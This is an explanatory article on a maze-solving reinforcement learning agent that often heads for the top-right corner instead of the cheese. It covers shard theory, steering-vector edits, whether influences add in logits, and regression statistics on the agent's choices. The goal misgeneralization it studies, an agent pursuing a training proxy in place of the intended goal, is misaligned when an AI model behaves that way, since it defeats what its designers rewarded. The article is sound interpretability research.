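# Testing whether competing influences add up in a maze-solving reinforcement learning agent

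## The maze agent and the idea of shards

The maze agent is a neural network with 3.5 million parameters that moves a mouse through a maze on a screen. It learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and a training algorithm strengthens whatever led to a numerical reward. The agent was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always near the top-right corner during training. When the cheese can be anywhere in the maze, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner instead. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a team under the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner studied this behaviour and changed where the mouse goes by editing numbers within the network, without retraining it.

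The team's interest came partly from shard theory, which describes a trained agent as having a set of influences on its decisions, each active in some situations and inactive in others. Sometimes two active influences will favour different moves, and the simplest account is that their effects add up. Researchers can test this account in the maze agent because it appears to have two tendencies, each of which they can strengthen or weaken separately.

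### The task and the training

The maze is one of 16 games in Procgen, a benchmark for separating agents that learn a skill from agents that memorise levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced it. A program generates each level from a seed, a number that fixes the layout. It uses Kruskal's algorithm, which joins neighbouring cells one pair at a time and skips any join that would close a loop, so exactly one route connects any two squares without doubling back. Mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25 squares, and walls fill the rest of the 25×25 grid when the maze is smaller. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner of the maze and can move in four directions or stay put. Reaching the cheese earns +10, the only reward, and ends the episode. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023)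 describes a close variant, with a yellow line in place of the cheese, in which an episode also ends after 500 steps without success.

In the original game, the cheese lies at a random spot. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) credits the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger with the idea of tying the goal to a place, so that an agent might learn the place instead of the goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues were the first to build such a maze, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained 15 networks, numbered 1 to 15. For network n, the cheese appeared on a random free square within the top-right n×n squares of the maze. Each network trained on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

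The training algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO. A network trained with PPO produces a policy (a probability for each action) and a value (an estimate of the reward still to come). The algorithm compares what followed an action with what the value estimate predicted. It then makes actions that turned out better than predicted more probable and the others less so, and it limits how far any single update can move the policy. Langosco and colleagues discounted reward by a factor of 0.999 per step, so cheese 100 steps away counts for about 9.05 instead of 10. An agent that maximised this discounted reward would always take the shortest path to the cheese, and its straight-line distance from the cheese would make no difference. They also added a small bonus for keeping the action probabilities spread out, which discourages the policy from giving one action nearly all the probability.

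Mini and colleagues worked mainly on the network with n=5. They chose it because it showed the behaviour they wanted to explain, was large enough to be hard to understand, and made choices that are easy to interpret as trade-offs between places on a map. The networks with n=1 and n=2 would have been less useful because they never went after cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares. Since the researchers picked the n=5 network for its interesting behaviour, what holds for it may not hold for the other networks.

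### Goal misgeneralization

By the end of training, the n=5 agent reached the cheese in practically every training maze, so its later detours to the corner do not come from too little practice. Langosco and colleagues call the phenomenon goal misgeneralization. In situations unlike those of its training, an agent keeps its abilities but earns little reward, because it acts as if it were optimising some other reward function R′ instead of the intended R. A mouse that reaches an empty corner of an unfamiliar maze without bumping into walls shows a failure of goal rather than capability. Goal misgeneralization requires training levels varied enough for the agent to learn a real skill, and a proxy, in this case the corner, that goes along with reward in training but not afterwards.

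To give "acts as if" a definite meaning, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path. The first is that an agent with some goal produced it. They average the path's probability over all candidate reward functions, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand. The second is that a device produced it, meaning a fixed rule that maps what lies ahead to the next action, and they average over such rules in the same way. They define goal misgeneralization as low reward together with a higher probability under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. They checked the definition in a 20×20 gridworld. Paths that ran straight to the goal's old position had a negative log-probability of 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation, where lower means more probable. For a policy that had memorised one route and wandered at random off it, the figures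 were 72 and 69, so it correctly did not count as goal-directed. The calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, so for the mazes they inferred the agent's apparent goal from its behaviour.

That inference was easy when training had kept the cheese in the corner itself, because the agent ignored cheese placed elsewhere and went to the corner. The n=5 agent behaves less consistently. Mini and colleagues collected test mazes in which the cheese was outside the top-right 5×5 squares and the agent had to choose between the two destinations, and it still reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In some other mazes it reached neither. "Corner pull" therefore means a tendency to head up and right, and the mouse may stop well short of the corner. No single proxy such as "reach the corner" describes an agent like this. A reward function that included both cheese and position might, which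 is one reason mixed behaviour alone cannot show that the network contains two separate influences.

### From image to action

At every time step the network receives a 64×64-pixel image of the whole maze, with three colour channels. It has no memory of earlier steps, so its outputs depend only on the current image. Researchers can therefore place the mouse on any square and observe the network's response.

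The image first passes through 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across a grid of numbers, called activations, and each filter produces a new grid, called a channel. The layers are grouped into three IMPALA blocks of five, named after the earlier reinforcement learning system from which Langosco and colleagues took the design. Each IMPALA block begins with one convolution and a pooling step that halves the grid's width and height by keeping only the largest value in each neighbourhood. Two residual blocks follow. Each residual block applies two more convolutions, each preceded by a ReLU (an operation that sets negative numbers to zero), and adds the result to its input. After the third IMPALA block, the network flattens the grids into one long list, and a fully connected layer processes the list and feeds the policy and value outputs.

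Mini and colleagues made their edits just after the first residual block of the second IMPALA block, after eight of the network's fifteen convolutions. By then, two pooling steps have shrunk the grid from 64×64 to 16×16, and with 128 channels the layer has 32,768 activations. Positions in each channel still correspond roughly to positions in the image. The convolutions use small filters that spread information only a short way at each step, so cheese in the top-left corner of the image can affect at most a 5×5 patch of each channel, and cheese in the middle at most a 10×10 patch. The grid is coarser than the maze, and each activation covers about one and a half maze squares in each direction.

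Seven convolutions, another pooling step and several ReLUs lie between this layer and the outputs. These operations can make the effect of one edit depend on another, since a ReLU passes on a change to a positive number but blocks a change to a number that stays below zero. The residual blocks add activations in the middle of the network, which does not guarantee that effects add in the final choice. If the effects of two large edits do add at the output, that regularity came from training, because the architecture does not require it.

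The policy output consists of 15 numbers, because all Procgen games share one set of 15 actions. In the maze only five different things can happen. Three of the outputs move the mouse left, three move it right, one moves it up, one moves it down, and the remaining seven do nothing. Each raw output is a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z₁ to z₁₅ into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₅))

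Summing the probabilities of the outputs that do the same thing gives the probability of each of the five actions.

Logits are the natural scale for testing whether influences add, because under softmax the ratio of two outputs' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits: pᵢ/pⱼ = exp(zᵢ − zⱼ). The logarithm of the odds is therefore zᵢ − zⱼ. When there are only two options, this log-odds is itself often called the "logit". The same change in log-odds can change the probability by very different amounts, depending on the starting odds. For example, an influence that adds 2.3 to the log-odds of one move over another multiplies the odds by ten. This raises the probability of the favoured move from 0.50 to 0.91 if the odds start even, but only from 0.99 to 0.999 if they start at 99 to 1.

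The duplicated outputs complicate this slightly. Raising all three "left" logits by the same amount raises the log-odds of going left by exactly that amount, but raising only one of them has a smaller effect. Log-odds between actions and differences between single logits are closely related but not identical, so researchers have to state which they use.

### Decision squares and vector fields

Seed 0 of the maze generator, which Turner's team used often, shows how the two tendencies interact. The mouse starts at the bottom left, and the cheese is on the left side of the maze. The routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner are the same until a fork near the middle, called the decision square. Because only one route leads to each destination, a maze has at most one decision square, and it has none when the cheese is on the way to the corner. During training, the agent hardly ever had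 to choose between the cheese and the corner this far from the corner, since the cheese was always near it and the two routes usually separated only within the top-right region, if at all.

To see the whole policy at once, Mini and colleagues put the mouse on each free square in turn, ran the network, and drew an arrow there, producing a vector field. Each arrow's horizontal part is the probability of moving right minus that of moving left, and its vertical part is the probability of moving up minus that of moving down. Suppose that at a fork where left leads to the cheese and up leads to the corner, the agent moves left with probability 0.60, up with 0.30, right with 0.04 and down with 0.02, and stays put with 0.04. The arrow then extends 0.56 to the left and 0.28 up, and the log-odds of cheese over corner are ln(0.60/0.30), or about 0.69. In seed 0, the arrows near the cheese lead to it,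 while a second set leads to the right-hand side and ends far below the top-right 5×5 squares.

Vector fields are good for spotting behaviour that nobody thought to measure, such as the early halt in seed 0. They are poor for testing whether influences add up. An arrow of zero length can mean that the mouse stays put or that it is equally likely to go left and right. The arrows also show probabilities, so a strong push in a direction that the agent already favours barely changes them. The probabilities at the decision square are more useful for measurement because they can be converted into log-odds.

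### Shards

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022 as an account of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), describes values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making" formed by reinforcement events. Each influence is called a shard. In the summary's example, a person's brain registers a reward when a friend smiles. Learning strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet or to tell a joke. This forms a "friendship-shard" that inclines the person to spend time with the friend when the friend is nearby.

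In the AI Alignment Forum's wiki entry on the theory, Udell and Noosphere89 extend the definition to artificial networks, where a shard is a computation that becomes active in particular contexts and steers behaviour. Reward strengthens the circuits that implement the shard, so similar inputs are more likely to activate it again.

The theory makes fairly specific predictions about the maze agent. In training, the mouse was rewarded only when it touched the cheese, which was always in the top-right part of the maze. Learning could have strengthened a tendency to approach cheese, a tendency to go up and right, or both, and no training maze penalised having both. If both formed, each should be strongest in situations like those in which it led to reward. Cheese near the top-right corner should then attract the mouse more than cheese at the far end of the maze, even at the same walking distance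 from the mouse. Turner also expected each shard to consist of smaller circuits that a researcher could manipulate individually.

Few agents are as well suited to testing this. Only one kind of event produced reward, so the agent's full history of reinforcement is known, which is never true of a person. The two candidate tendencies favour different squares, so anyone can see which one prevailed. Before releasing results, the team asked readers to assign probabilities to three possibilities: the network plans toward a single objective, it has several goals activated by context, or it has something stranger than either.

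The definition leaves a lot unspecified. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior*, a later study of a maze-solving policy, treats what a shard is mechanistically as an open question. An agent that goes to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others fits the description "contextually activated influences" almost regardless of how it computes its choices. The definition also doesn't specify how two shards combine when both are active. They might add, one might suppress the other, or the maze might determine how much each counts.

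## What it would mean for influences to add up

In the simplest case, two active shards each raise the logits of the moves they favour, and the network adds up the contributions. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, a summary from a training programme for alignment researchers, describes how this could happen when a new situation resembles several in which the agent earned reward. Each matching shard runs largely independently of the others and gives high log-probabilities to the actions it favours. In the last layer, these are "all added together and then softmaxed".

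As a formula, the hypothesis is that the logit of action a in situation s equals

z(a, s) = g₁(s) · u₁(a, s) + g₂(s) · u₂(a, s) + …

with one term for each influence. The number uᵢ(a, s) is the influence's preference, meaning how strongly it favours action a. It depends on the situation because the way to the cheese may be left in one maze and up in another. The number gᵢ(s) is a context gate. It scales how much the whole influence counts in that situation, and it is zero when the shard is inactive.

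At a decision square, each influence contributes a single number to the difference between the logit of the move towards the cheese and the logit of the move towards the corner. This difference is the log-odds of cheese over corner. Suppose the cheese influence contributes +3 and the corner pull −1.5. The log-odds are then +1.5, so if the agent makes one of these two moves, it moves towards the cheese with probability 0.82. In a second maze, the cheese lies further from the corner and its gate is half as large, so the cheese influence contributes only +1.5 and the odds are even. The contributions add in both mazes, although the context has changed one of them. Influences can therefore add up and also depend on context, and evidence for one property is not evidence for the other.

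*ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) describes similar machinery, in which loosely coupled circuits compete through a softmax, each favouring some behaviour that earned reward in the past. The essay suggests that the circuits' effects might not separate if one circuit feeds activation into another, so that strengthening the first strengthens both, or if all the circuits are so entangled that none has an effect of its own. It also notes that in convolutional networks that recognise images, later features depend on a great many earlier ones, whereas the additions in residual blocks might encourage separable circuits. The maze agent has both convolutions and residual blocks, so its architecture doesn't clearly indicate whether effects will separate.

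### Activations, logits and probabilities

Mini and colleagues steer the agent by replacing the activations h at the middle layer with h + αv, where v is a steering vector and α sets its strength and sign. Adding a second vector w, scaled by β, gives h + αv + βw. The researcher does this addition and could do it in any network, so it is not evidence of how the network combines influences.

Additive composition means that the effects of separate edits on the network's output logits sum when the edits are combined. If one edit lowers the log-odds of cheese over corner by 3 and another lowers them by 2, both together should lower them by 5. This is worth testing because the network could violate it.

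Effects could instead add on probabilities, as they would if the agent in effect tossed a weighted coin at every step to decide which influence controls the move. Suppose the cheese influence is in control 80% of the time and the corner pull 20%. If the agent moves towards the cheese with probability 0.98 under the cheese influence and 0.05 under the corner pull, the overall probability is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.05, or about 0.79. A stronger preference for cheese cannot raise the total above 0.81 unless the coin's weighting changes. When logits add, by contrast, a strong enough preference can bring the probability arbitrarily close to 1.

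### The interaction contrast

To test additive composition, a researcher needs the log-odds L under four conditions in the same maze, with the mouse on the same square: with neither edit, with each edit alone, and with both. The interaction contrast is

I = L(both) − L(first only) − L(second only) + L(neither)

and it is zero if the effects add. In the first maze above, imagine that the first edit removes the cheese influence, which lowers the log-odds by 3, and that the second strengthens the corner pull, which lowers them by 2.

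| Edits | Log-odds of cheese over corner | Probability of cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | +1.5 | 0.82 |
| First only | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| Second only | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Both, if the effects add | −3.5 | 0.03 |

The contrast in log-odds is −3.5 + 1.5 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 0. Adding the changes in probability gives an impossible result, because the first edit lowers the probability by 0.64 and the second by 0.44, so both together would bring it to −0.26. Computing the contrast from the four probabilities instead of the log-odds would give about +0.29 and suggest an interaction that is absent from the log-odds.

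Now suppose the log-odds with both edits are −2.5. The contrast is then +1, and the combined effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects. At −5 the contrast is −1.5, and the combined effect is larger than the sum. The probability of going to the cheese is 0.08 at −2.5, 0.03 at −3.5 (exact addition) and 0.007 at −5, so in all three cases an observer would see a mouse that nearly always ignores the cheese. A picture in which two edits both seem to work, like the one Mini and colleagues give for their two steering vectors, is therefore compatible with addition and with sizeable interactions in either direction.

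The formula with gates can be correct even when the contrast is not zero. Suppose that the corner pull counts for 1.5 times as much when no cheese is in view, and that the first edit, by removing the cheese influence, also triggers this change. The log-odds are then −2.25 with the first edit alone and −5.25 with both, so the contrast is −1. The logits are still a weighted sum of two influences, but one edit has changed both gates. The contrast can also differ from zero when both edits act on the same influence, for instance if one halves its gate and the other halves its preference. A contribution of 3 falls to 1.5 under either edit and to 0.75 under both, which gives a contrast of +0.75. Additive composition therefore requires both that the logits are a weighted sum and that neither edit changes the other's effect.

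The maze agent is convenient for this kind of measurement because its outputs for a given image are exact and don't have to be estimated from repeated runs. The contrast can still vary between mazes, however. If it is +2 in half of them and −2 in the other half, the average is zero even though the effects don't add up in any maze. Researchers would therefore have to report the spread as well as the mean.

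### From the middle layer to the output

If the rest of the network only multiplied activations by fixed weights and added constants, the effects of edits to the middle layer would always add up. For original activations h and edits v and w, the output would be W(h + v + w) + b, where W holds the weights and b the constants. The edits would change the output by Wv and Ww separately, and by Wv + Ww together. The ReLUs and the pooling step after the middle layer break this additivity.

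The effects of two edits can fail to add up when a single unit passes its input through a ReLU to a logit. If the input is 3 and each edit lowers it by 2, either edit alone reduces the logit from 3 to 1. Together they bring the input to −1, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the logit falls by 3 instead of 4. The combined effect can also be larger than the sum of the separate effects. If the input starts at −1 and each edit raises it by 1, neither edit alone changes the logit, but together they raise it from 0 to 1.

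Edits can interact in the pooling step too. Suppose a neighbourhood contains a 5 and a 4. Lowering the 5 by 3 reduces the maximum by only 1, because the 4 is then the largest value, and lowering the 4 by 3 changes nothing. Lowering both by 3 reduces the maximum to 2, a drop of 3.

The network is linear between such switches, so the contrast is exactly zero as long as every ReLU stays in the same state, on or off, and every pooling step selects the same position under all four conditions. If any of these switches, addition is no longer guaranteed, though it can still hold approximately if the switches are few or their effects cancel. Steering vectors can change any activation at the maze agent's middle layer, so some switching is likely.

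A researcher can check for switching with a single vector. In a linear stretch, doubling the vector doubles its effect on the logits, and reversing its sign reverses the effect. Even if the agent fails this check, the effects of two different vectors may still add up. For example, subtracting a vector twice might have no more effect than subtracting it once, because the first subtraction already turned off every unit that responds to cheese. A second vector that acts through other units would still have its full effect.

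The duplicated outputs bring a complication of their own. Because Mini and colleagues sum the probabilities of the three "left" outputs, the log-odds of left over up are

log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)) − z₄

where z₁ to z₃ are the logits for left and z₄ is the one for up. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is not linear, and merging can create an interaction out of logits that add perfectly. Suppose that all three "left" logits start at 0 and that two edits each raise a different one by 3. Each edit alone raises the merged value by 2.00, but both together raise it by only 2.62, which gives a contrast of −1.37. If both edits raise the same output instead, the contrast is +0.91. The problem never arises between up and down, which have one output each. Researchers could compute the contrast for the 15 logits separately as well as for the merged actions, to see whether an interaction arises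 within the network or only in the bookkeeping.

The log-odds also depend on what the cheese move is compared with. At the fork in the earlier example, where the cheese move had probability 0.60, the log-odds were 0.69 for cheese over corner but ln(0.60/0.40), or 0.41, for cheese over everything else. An edit that makes the mouse more likely to stand still can change the log-odds of cheese over everything else without changing those of cheese over corner. Readers therefore can't calculate the log-odds of cheese over corner from published probabilities for the cheese move alone.

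### Gates that could fit anything

If the gates can take any value in any maze, the additive formula fits every possible behaviour. Suppose one influence favours the cheese by 1 logit and another favours the corner by 1 logit. If the agent's log-odds are +2.3 in one maze, a cheese gate of 2.3 and a corner gate of 0 match them exactly. If they are −0.7 in another, a cheese gate of 0 and a corner gate of 0.7 do the same. This method would also fit an agent that looks up its moves in a random table. Over 1,000 mazes, it uses 2,000 adjustable numbers to fit 1,000 observations, so the perfect fit is no evidence of shards.

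Editing the network does not remove this freedom. If researchers can decide after seeing the results that an edit to the cheese influence also altered the corner gate, some choice of gates will explain any interaction contrast. A meaningful test requires them to specify beforehand which features of the maze each gate depends on, the form of that dependence, and which edit acts on which influence. They could, for example, fit the cheese gate as a function of the distance between cheese and corner in one set of mazes, then use it to predict the agent's choices in another. The interaction contrast requires less to be specified in advance. If each edit changes only its own influence's contribution, the log-odds under the first three conditions determine the log-odds under the fourth.

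*A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* is an informal attempt to quantify the gates. Its example has two shards, one for eating doughnuts and one for staying thin, and each has a number of bids that depends on the context. A doughnut in the room gives the doughnut shard 10 bids, and a doughnut next door gives it 5. With doughnuts in both places, the shard has 15 bids if contexts add and 50 if they multiply, and the post leaves that question to experiments. The question concerns only how contexts combine within one gate, and two influences could add in the logits either way.

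A reply under the post applies the framework to an agent that looks for cheese in a maze, with one shard for the cheese and one for the upper-right corner. Finding that no consistent function from contexts to bids predicts the agent's behaviour would count against such a model. So would finding that the only functions that predict it are no shorter than a list, like the recipe with 2,000 gates, that gives the agent's move in every situation.

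### Bids to a planner

Shard theorists often describe shards as bidding for plans, which is a different mechanism from adding logits. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* sets out a version in which the agent uses a world model to predict the results of its actions, and each shard bids for plans whose predicted results it favours. The bids could add up perfectly without the action logits doing so. Suppose a planner compares total bids and nearly always carries out the winning plan, with log-odds of 4 in its favour. The cheese plan has a total bid of 3 and the corner plan has 2. One edit takes 0.75 from the cheese plan, and another gives 0.75 to the corner plan. Neither edit alone changes the winner, so the log-odds of cheese over corner stay at +4. Together they make the corner plan win by 2.75 to 2.25, and the log-odds drop to −4. The interaction contrast is therefore −8, even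 though the bids add up perfectly.

In the discussion under the summary, its author calls the log-probability account speculation, but more specific and easier to falsify than the usual statements of the theory. Those statements don't specify what form the bids take, how much weight each shard has or how the bids turn into an action. The author neither agrees nor disagrees with the additive account, and recommends studying the inside of policy networks to find out whether it is right. In the summary itself, the author also doubts that much follows from the definition of a shard alone, having found it hard to derive any prediction that was both falsifiable and non-obvious for agents trained the way the maze agent was.

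A later proposal, *Operationalizing the definition of a shard*, defines shards without using action logits. It would record the changes that reinforcement learning makes to a network's weights and train a sparse autoencoder on them. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to reconstruct each change from a small number of recurring directions, and each direction would count as a shard. Shards in this sense could exist even if their effects on the logits did not add up. A large interaction contrast in the maze agent would therefore be evidence against the additive formula, but much of shard theory would be unaffected.

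### What readers predicted

Readers answered the question about the agent's goals before the results came out. It was one of many that Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, asked in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*. Another was whether the team would conclude that the policy contained at least two sub-policies "in combination", one roughly pursuing the cheese and the other the top-right corner. The team members had recorded their own predictions during the project, and Turner promised to share the results whether or not they were impressive.

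Two readers gave this 60%, one gave it 65% and one gave it 70%. The reader who answered 65% had already talked to the team about its results. Another reader answered 85%, but had been studying an agent trained on a related Procgen game and so was not predicting from theory alone. One reader declined to give a number and wrote "conclude what you want". This is a fair objection, because the question asked about the team's verdict instead of a measurement.

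The word "combination" was loose enough that the same readers could all expect two sub-policies in combination while holding very different views about the network's goals. The reader who put 85% on two sub-policies also put 80% on the network planning towards a single objective. The reader who answered 70% gave 60% to several goals activated by context. One of those who answered 60% gave only 20% to several contextual goals, and 70% to something weirder.

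Other questions were more relevant to testing addition. Turner asked whether one could change where the agent was trying to go without affecting its general ability to solve mazes. Answers ranged from about 12% to 80%. If the two cannot be separated, an edit may change the log-odds by making the mouse worse at finding its way. Turner also listed ten statements about how each distance in the maze would affect whether the mouse takes the cheese, with the other distances held constant. One reader gave a 90% chance that the mouse is more likely to take cheese that is closer to the top-right square in a straight line. Predictions like this restrict the gates in advance, but they specify only the direction of an effect, not its size.

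Turner did not ask how the combined effect of two edits would compare with their separate effects, so the replies contain no forecast of the interaction contrast. One commenter asked whether the team had also written down what it would expect if a particular assumption was false. Without that, the commenter pointed out, people can explain away a failed prediction and keep the assumptions they are most attached to. For additive composition, the team would have had to state in advance how large the contrast would need to be for it to abandon the idea.

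## How the choice between cheese and corner depends on the maze

Turner's ten statements about distances concerned the agent as Langosco and colleagues had trained it, so the team could check them by running it in many mazes. Mini and colleagues did this in their first write-up. A reader, Dan Braun, warned that some of their estimates might be unreliable. Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner (2023) repeated the analysis with more checks in *Behavioural Statistics for a Maze-Solving Agent*.

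The team drew 10,000 seeds at random from the first million and ran the agent once in each maze. They kept only mazes with a decision square and with cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares, which left 5,239. Always predicting "cheese" is right in 71.4% of these, so a useful model has to beat that baseline.

No model could reach 100% accuracy, because the agent samples its moves from its action probabilities. In a maze where the mouse gets the cheese in 70% of runs, the best possible prediction for a single run is right 70% of the time. With one run per maze, we can't tell how much of a model's error comes from chance and how much from something the model leaves out.

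### Three distances

The team considered eleven properties of a maze. Ten of them come from five distances, each measured both in a straight line and in steps along the corridors. One is the distance between the cheese and the decision square, and the other four are the distances from each of these to the top-right square and to the top-right 5×5 region. The eleventh property is how far the cheese is from the bottom-left corner of the game grid.

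Grietzer and Turner fitted a separate logistic regression for each property, modeling the log-odds that the mouse gets the cheese as a constant plus a coefficient times the property. They fitted each model to 80% of the mazes, measured how often it predicted the outcome correctly in the other 20%, and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits.

Each of the six distances that involve the cheese predicted the outcome better than the baseline when used alone, with accuracies between 73.2% and 77.5%. Their coefficients were negative, so the mouse got the cheese less often when that distance was greater. The four distances between the decision square and the corner were slightly less accurate than the baseline, as was the eleventh property.

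Grietzer and Turner settled on three of the six, which together predict the outcome with 82.4% accuracy.

| Distance | Accuracy on its own | Coefficient in the joint model | Accuracy of the joint model without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | 77.3% | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | 75.4% | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | 76.1% | −0.516 | 81.7% |

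If a, b and c stand for the three distances in this order, the model is

log-odds of getting the cheese = 1.355 − 1.405a − 0.577b − 0.516c

The distances in this model are most likely measured in standard deviations from their averages, not in maze squares. If these coefficients were per square, cheese ten squares from the corner would have log-odds below −12, and the mouse would practically never reach it. If so, the mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.79 when all three distances are average. Moving the cheese one standard deviation further from the corner, with the other two distances unchanged, lowers the probability to 0.49, and moving it one standard deviation closer raises it to 0.94. Mini and colleagues caution that the sizes of such coefficients are unreliable, and put more weight on their signs.

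The distance from the cheese to the top-right square matters most. It measures how much the cheese's position resembles its positions in training, and shard theory predicts its negative coefficient. The effect cannot come from mazes where the cheese lies on the mouse's way to the corner, because the team excluded them. The second distance is the length of the walk from the fork to the cheese. The third is the distance between the same two points ignoring walls, so it is small when the cheese is just across a wall from the fork, even if the walk is long.

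The three distances eliminate about 38% of the baseline's errors. Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent's goal depends on the maze and is not chosen at random.

### Correlated distances

The two distances between the decision square and the cheese are closely related, with a correlation of 0.886, because longer walks tend to lead to more distant places. Few mazes have one large distance and one small one, so many ways of dividing the effect between them fit the data about equally well, and the regression's division may be an accident of the sample. This problem is called multicollinearity, and Braun warned that it can make even the sign of a coefficient misleading.

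A common measure of the problem is the variance inflation factor, the ratio of a coefficient's variance to what it would be if the property were uncorrelated with the others. Values above 4 are a warning sign. In the model with three distances, the factor is only 1.05 for the distance from the cheese to the corner. For the other two it is 4.64 and 4.66, so their standard errors are slightly more than double what they would otherwise be. In a model with all six cheese distances, the straight-line distances to the top-right square and to the top-right 5×5 region have factors of about 108, because they measure nearly the same thing.

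On a statistician's advice, Grietzer and Turner checked which coefficients kept their sign as they added other distances to the model or removed them. In the model with all six distances, which predicted 84.1% of outcomes, only the three distances in the table kept clearly negative coefficients. Of the other three coefficients, two turned positive and one was almost zero. The same pattern appeared in dozens of repetitions.

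Grietzer and Turner also fitted the model to 200 random subsets of the distances. The coefficients for the two distances between the decision square and the cheese never changed sign, while the coefficient for the distance from the cheese to the corner did a few times. The later paper by Mini and colleagues reports no sign changes for any of the three. It also gives the coefficient for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese in the six-distance model as +0.523, where Grietzer and Turner give −0.523. The paper's text describes this sign as stable, so the plus is probably a misprint.

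Grietzer and Turner describe their procedure as non-rigorous, and their statistician knew of no rigorous method that was easy to apply. A stable sign makes it less likely that a coefficient is a by-product of the other distances in the model, but the agent could still be responding to something that varies with that distance rather than to the distance itself.

### The fourth distance

The first write-up found four useful distances, which together predicted 83.3% of outcomes, against a baseline of 69.1% in that sample. The fourth was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the top-right 5×5 region. Its coefficient was +1.326, so the mouse was more likely to take the cheese when the decision square was farther from the corner. Mini and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a decision square near the corner is more like the situations in which the mouse earned its reward.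 They said the result confused them and speculated that it was an artefact.

They had kept this distance because the predictions got worse without it. Grietzer and Turner instead required the sign of its coefficient to be stable, and it isn't. Used alone, the distance has a negative coefficient and an accuracy of 70.8%, slightly below the baseline. It helps only in models where its coefficient is positive. Several of the rejected distances behave like this. Adding almost any one of them to the three in the table improves the predictions, but adding two improves them little more than adding one. Grietzer and Turner could think of no intuitive mechanism for these effects and judged the fourth distance an artefact.

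That conclusion may be too strong, because the estimate of a real effect can also change sign when the model includes other variables. Forks far from the corner occur mainly in large mazes, where the cheese is often far from the corner too. This could hide a positive effect of the fork's distance until the model accounts for the cheese's position.

The layout of the mazes supports this reading. Only one route connects any two squares, so the route from the cheese to the corner always passes through the decision square, and its length is the sum of the two parts. If a model already includes the steps from the decision square to the cheese, adding the steps from the cheese to the corner provides the same information as adding the steps from the decision square to the corner. When Grietzer and Turner added the steps from the cheese to the corner to their three distances, the coefficient was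 +1.099. It fell to +0.038 when they also added the original fourth distance. Both distances seem to capture the same effect: the mouse takes the cheese more often when the corner is further away. A corner pull that weakens with distance would produce this effect, and so would a fixed reward for reaching the corner that counts for less the later it comes.

### Straight-line distance to the cheese

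Before the project began, Turner proposed a behavioural experiment to test whether the straight-line distance from the mouse to the cheese matters once walking distance is taken into account. Shard theory led Turner to expect an effect, whereas an agent that simply maximised discounted reward would show none. The first write-up presented the effect among its main findings, and the later paper also concludes that being visually close to the cheese activates the agent's pursuit of it.

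The evidence for an effect of straight-line distance is weak. Dropping it from the three-distance model lowers accuracy from 82.4% to 81.7%, a difference of about 37 mazes in 5,239. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping it did not lower accuracy. This surprised Grietzer and Turner, since their other results held up in the second batch, and they called it their biggest source of doubt about the effect. The paper states that its conclusions held in a second set of mazes and does not mention the exception. Turner later regretted making the effect a headline result. In regressions on Langosco and colleagues' other networks, the coefficient for straight-line distance was often close to zero.

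Dropping the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese lowers accuracy even less, by 0.5 percentage points. When either distance is missing, the other can largely replace it, but dropping both lowers accuracy to 77.3%. The regression therefore shows fairly clearly that some kind of distance between the decision square and the cheese matters, but it hardly distinguishes between the two kinds. Grietzer and Turner are still confident about the number of steps, mainly because of what they saw when they changed mazes by hand.

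### Mazes edited by hand

In these edits, the team rearranged walls to lengthen the path from the decision square to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances. Grietzer and Turner report that this reliably made the mouse less likely to head for the cheese. Mini and colleagues show a pair of mazes in which the longer path makes the mouse far less likely to do so.

The edits also address a weakness in the regression, which records only whether the mouse reached the cheese. A longer path gives the mouse more chances to turn back. If it turned back with probability 0.02 at every step, it would reach cheese 10 steps away in 82% of runs but cheese 40 steps away in only 45%, even if it set off towards both equally often. In the edited mazes, the team measured the probability that the mouse's first move was towards the cheese, which doesn't depend on what happens later on the path.

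Another comparison concerns the distance from the cheese to the corner. In one maze, the cheese is near the corner, and the mouse makes a four-square detour to get it on the way there. In a second maze, the cheese is further from the corner, and the mouse ignores it even though the detour is only two squares. If the mouse's preference for cheese depended only on the length of the detour, it would have done the opposite.

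The team found it harder to make suitable edits for testing the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the few they tried gave suggestive but mixed results. They published examples of their edits but no counts, so "reliably" reflects their experience with the maze editor. Moving walls can also change more than the intended distance, for example by creating new dead ends near the fork.

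### Why the regression cannot test addition

A logistic regression with one coefficient for each distance assumes that the distances' effects on the log-odds add up, meaning that no distance's effect depends on the others. Because the model assumes this, a good fit is at most weak evidence for it. A researcher could test the assumption by adding interaction terms, such as the product of two distances, and checking whether their coefficients differ from zero. Neither Mini and colleagues nor Grietzer and Turner report a model with such terms.

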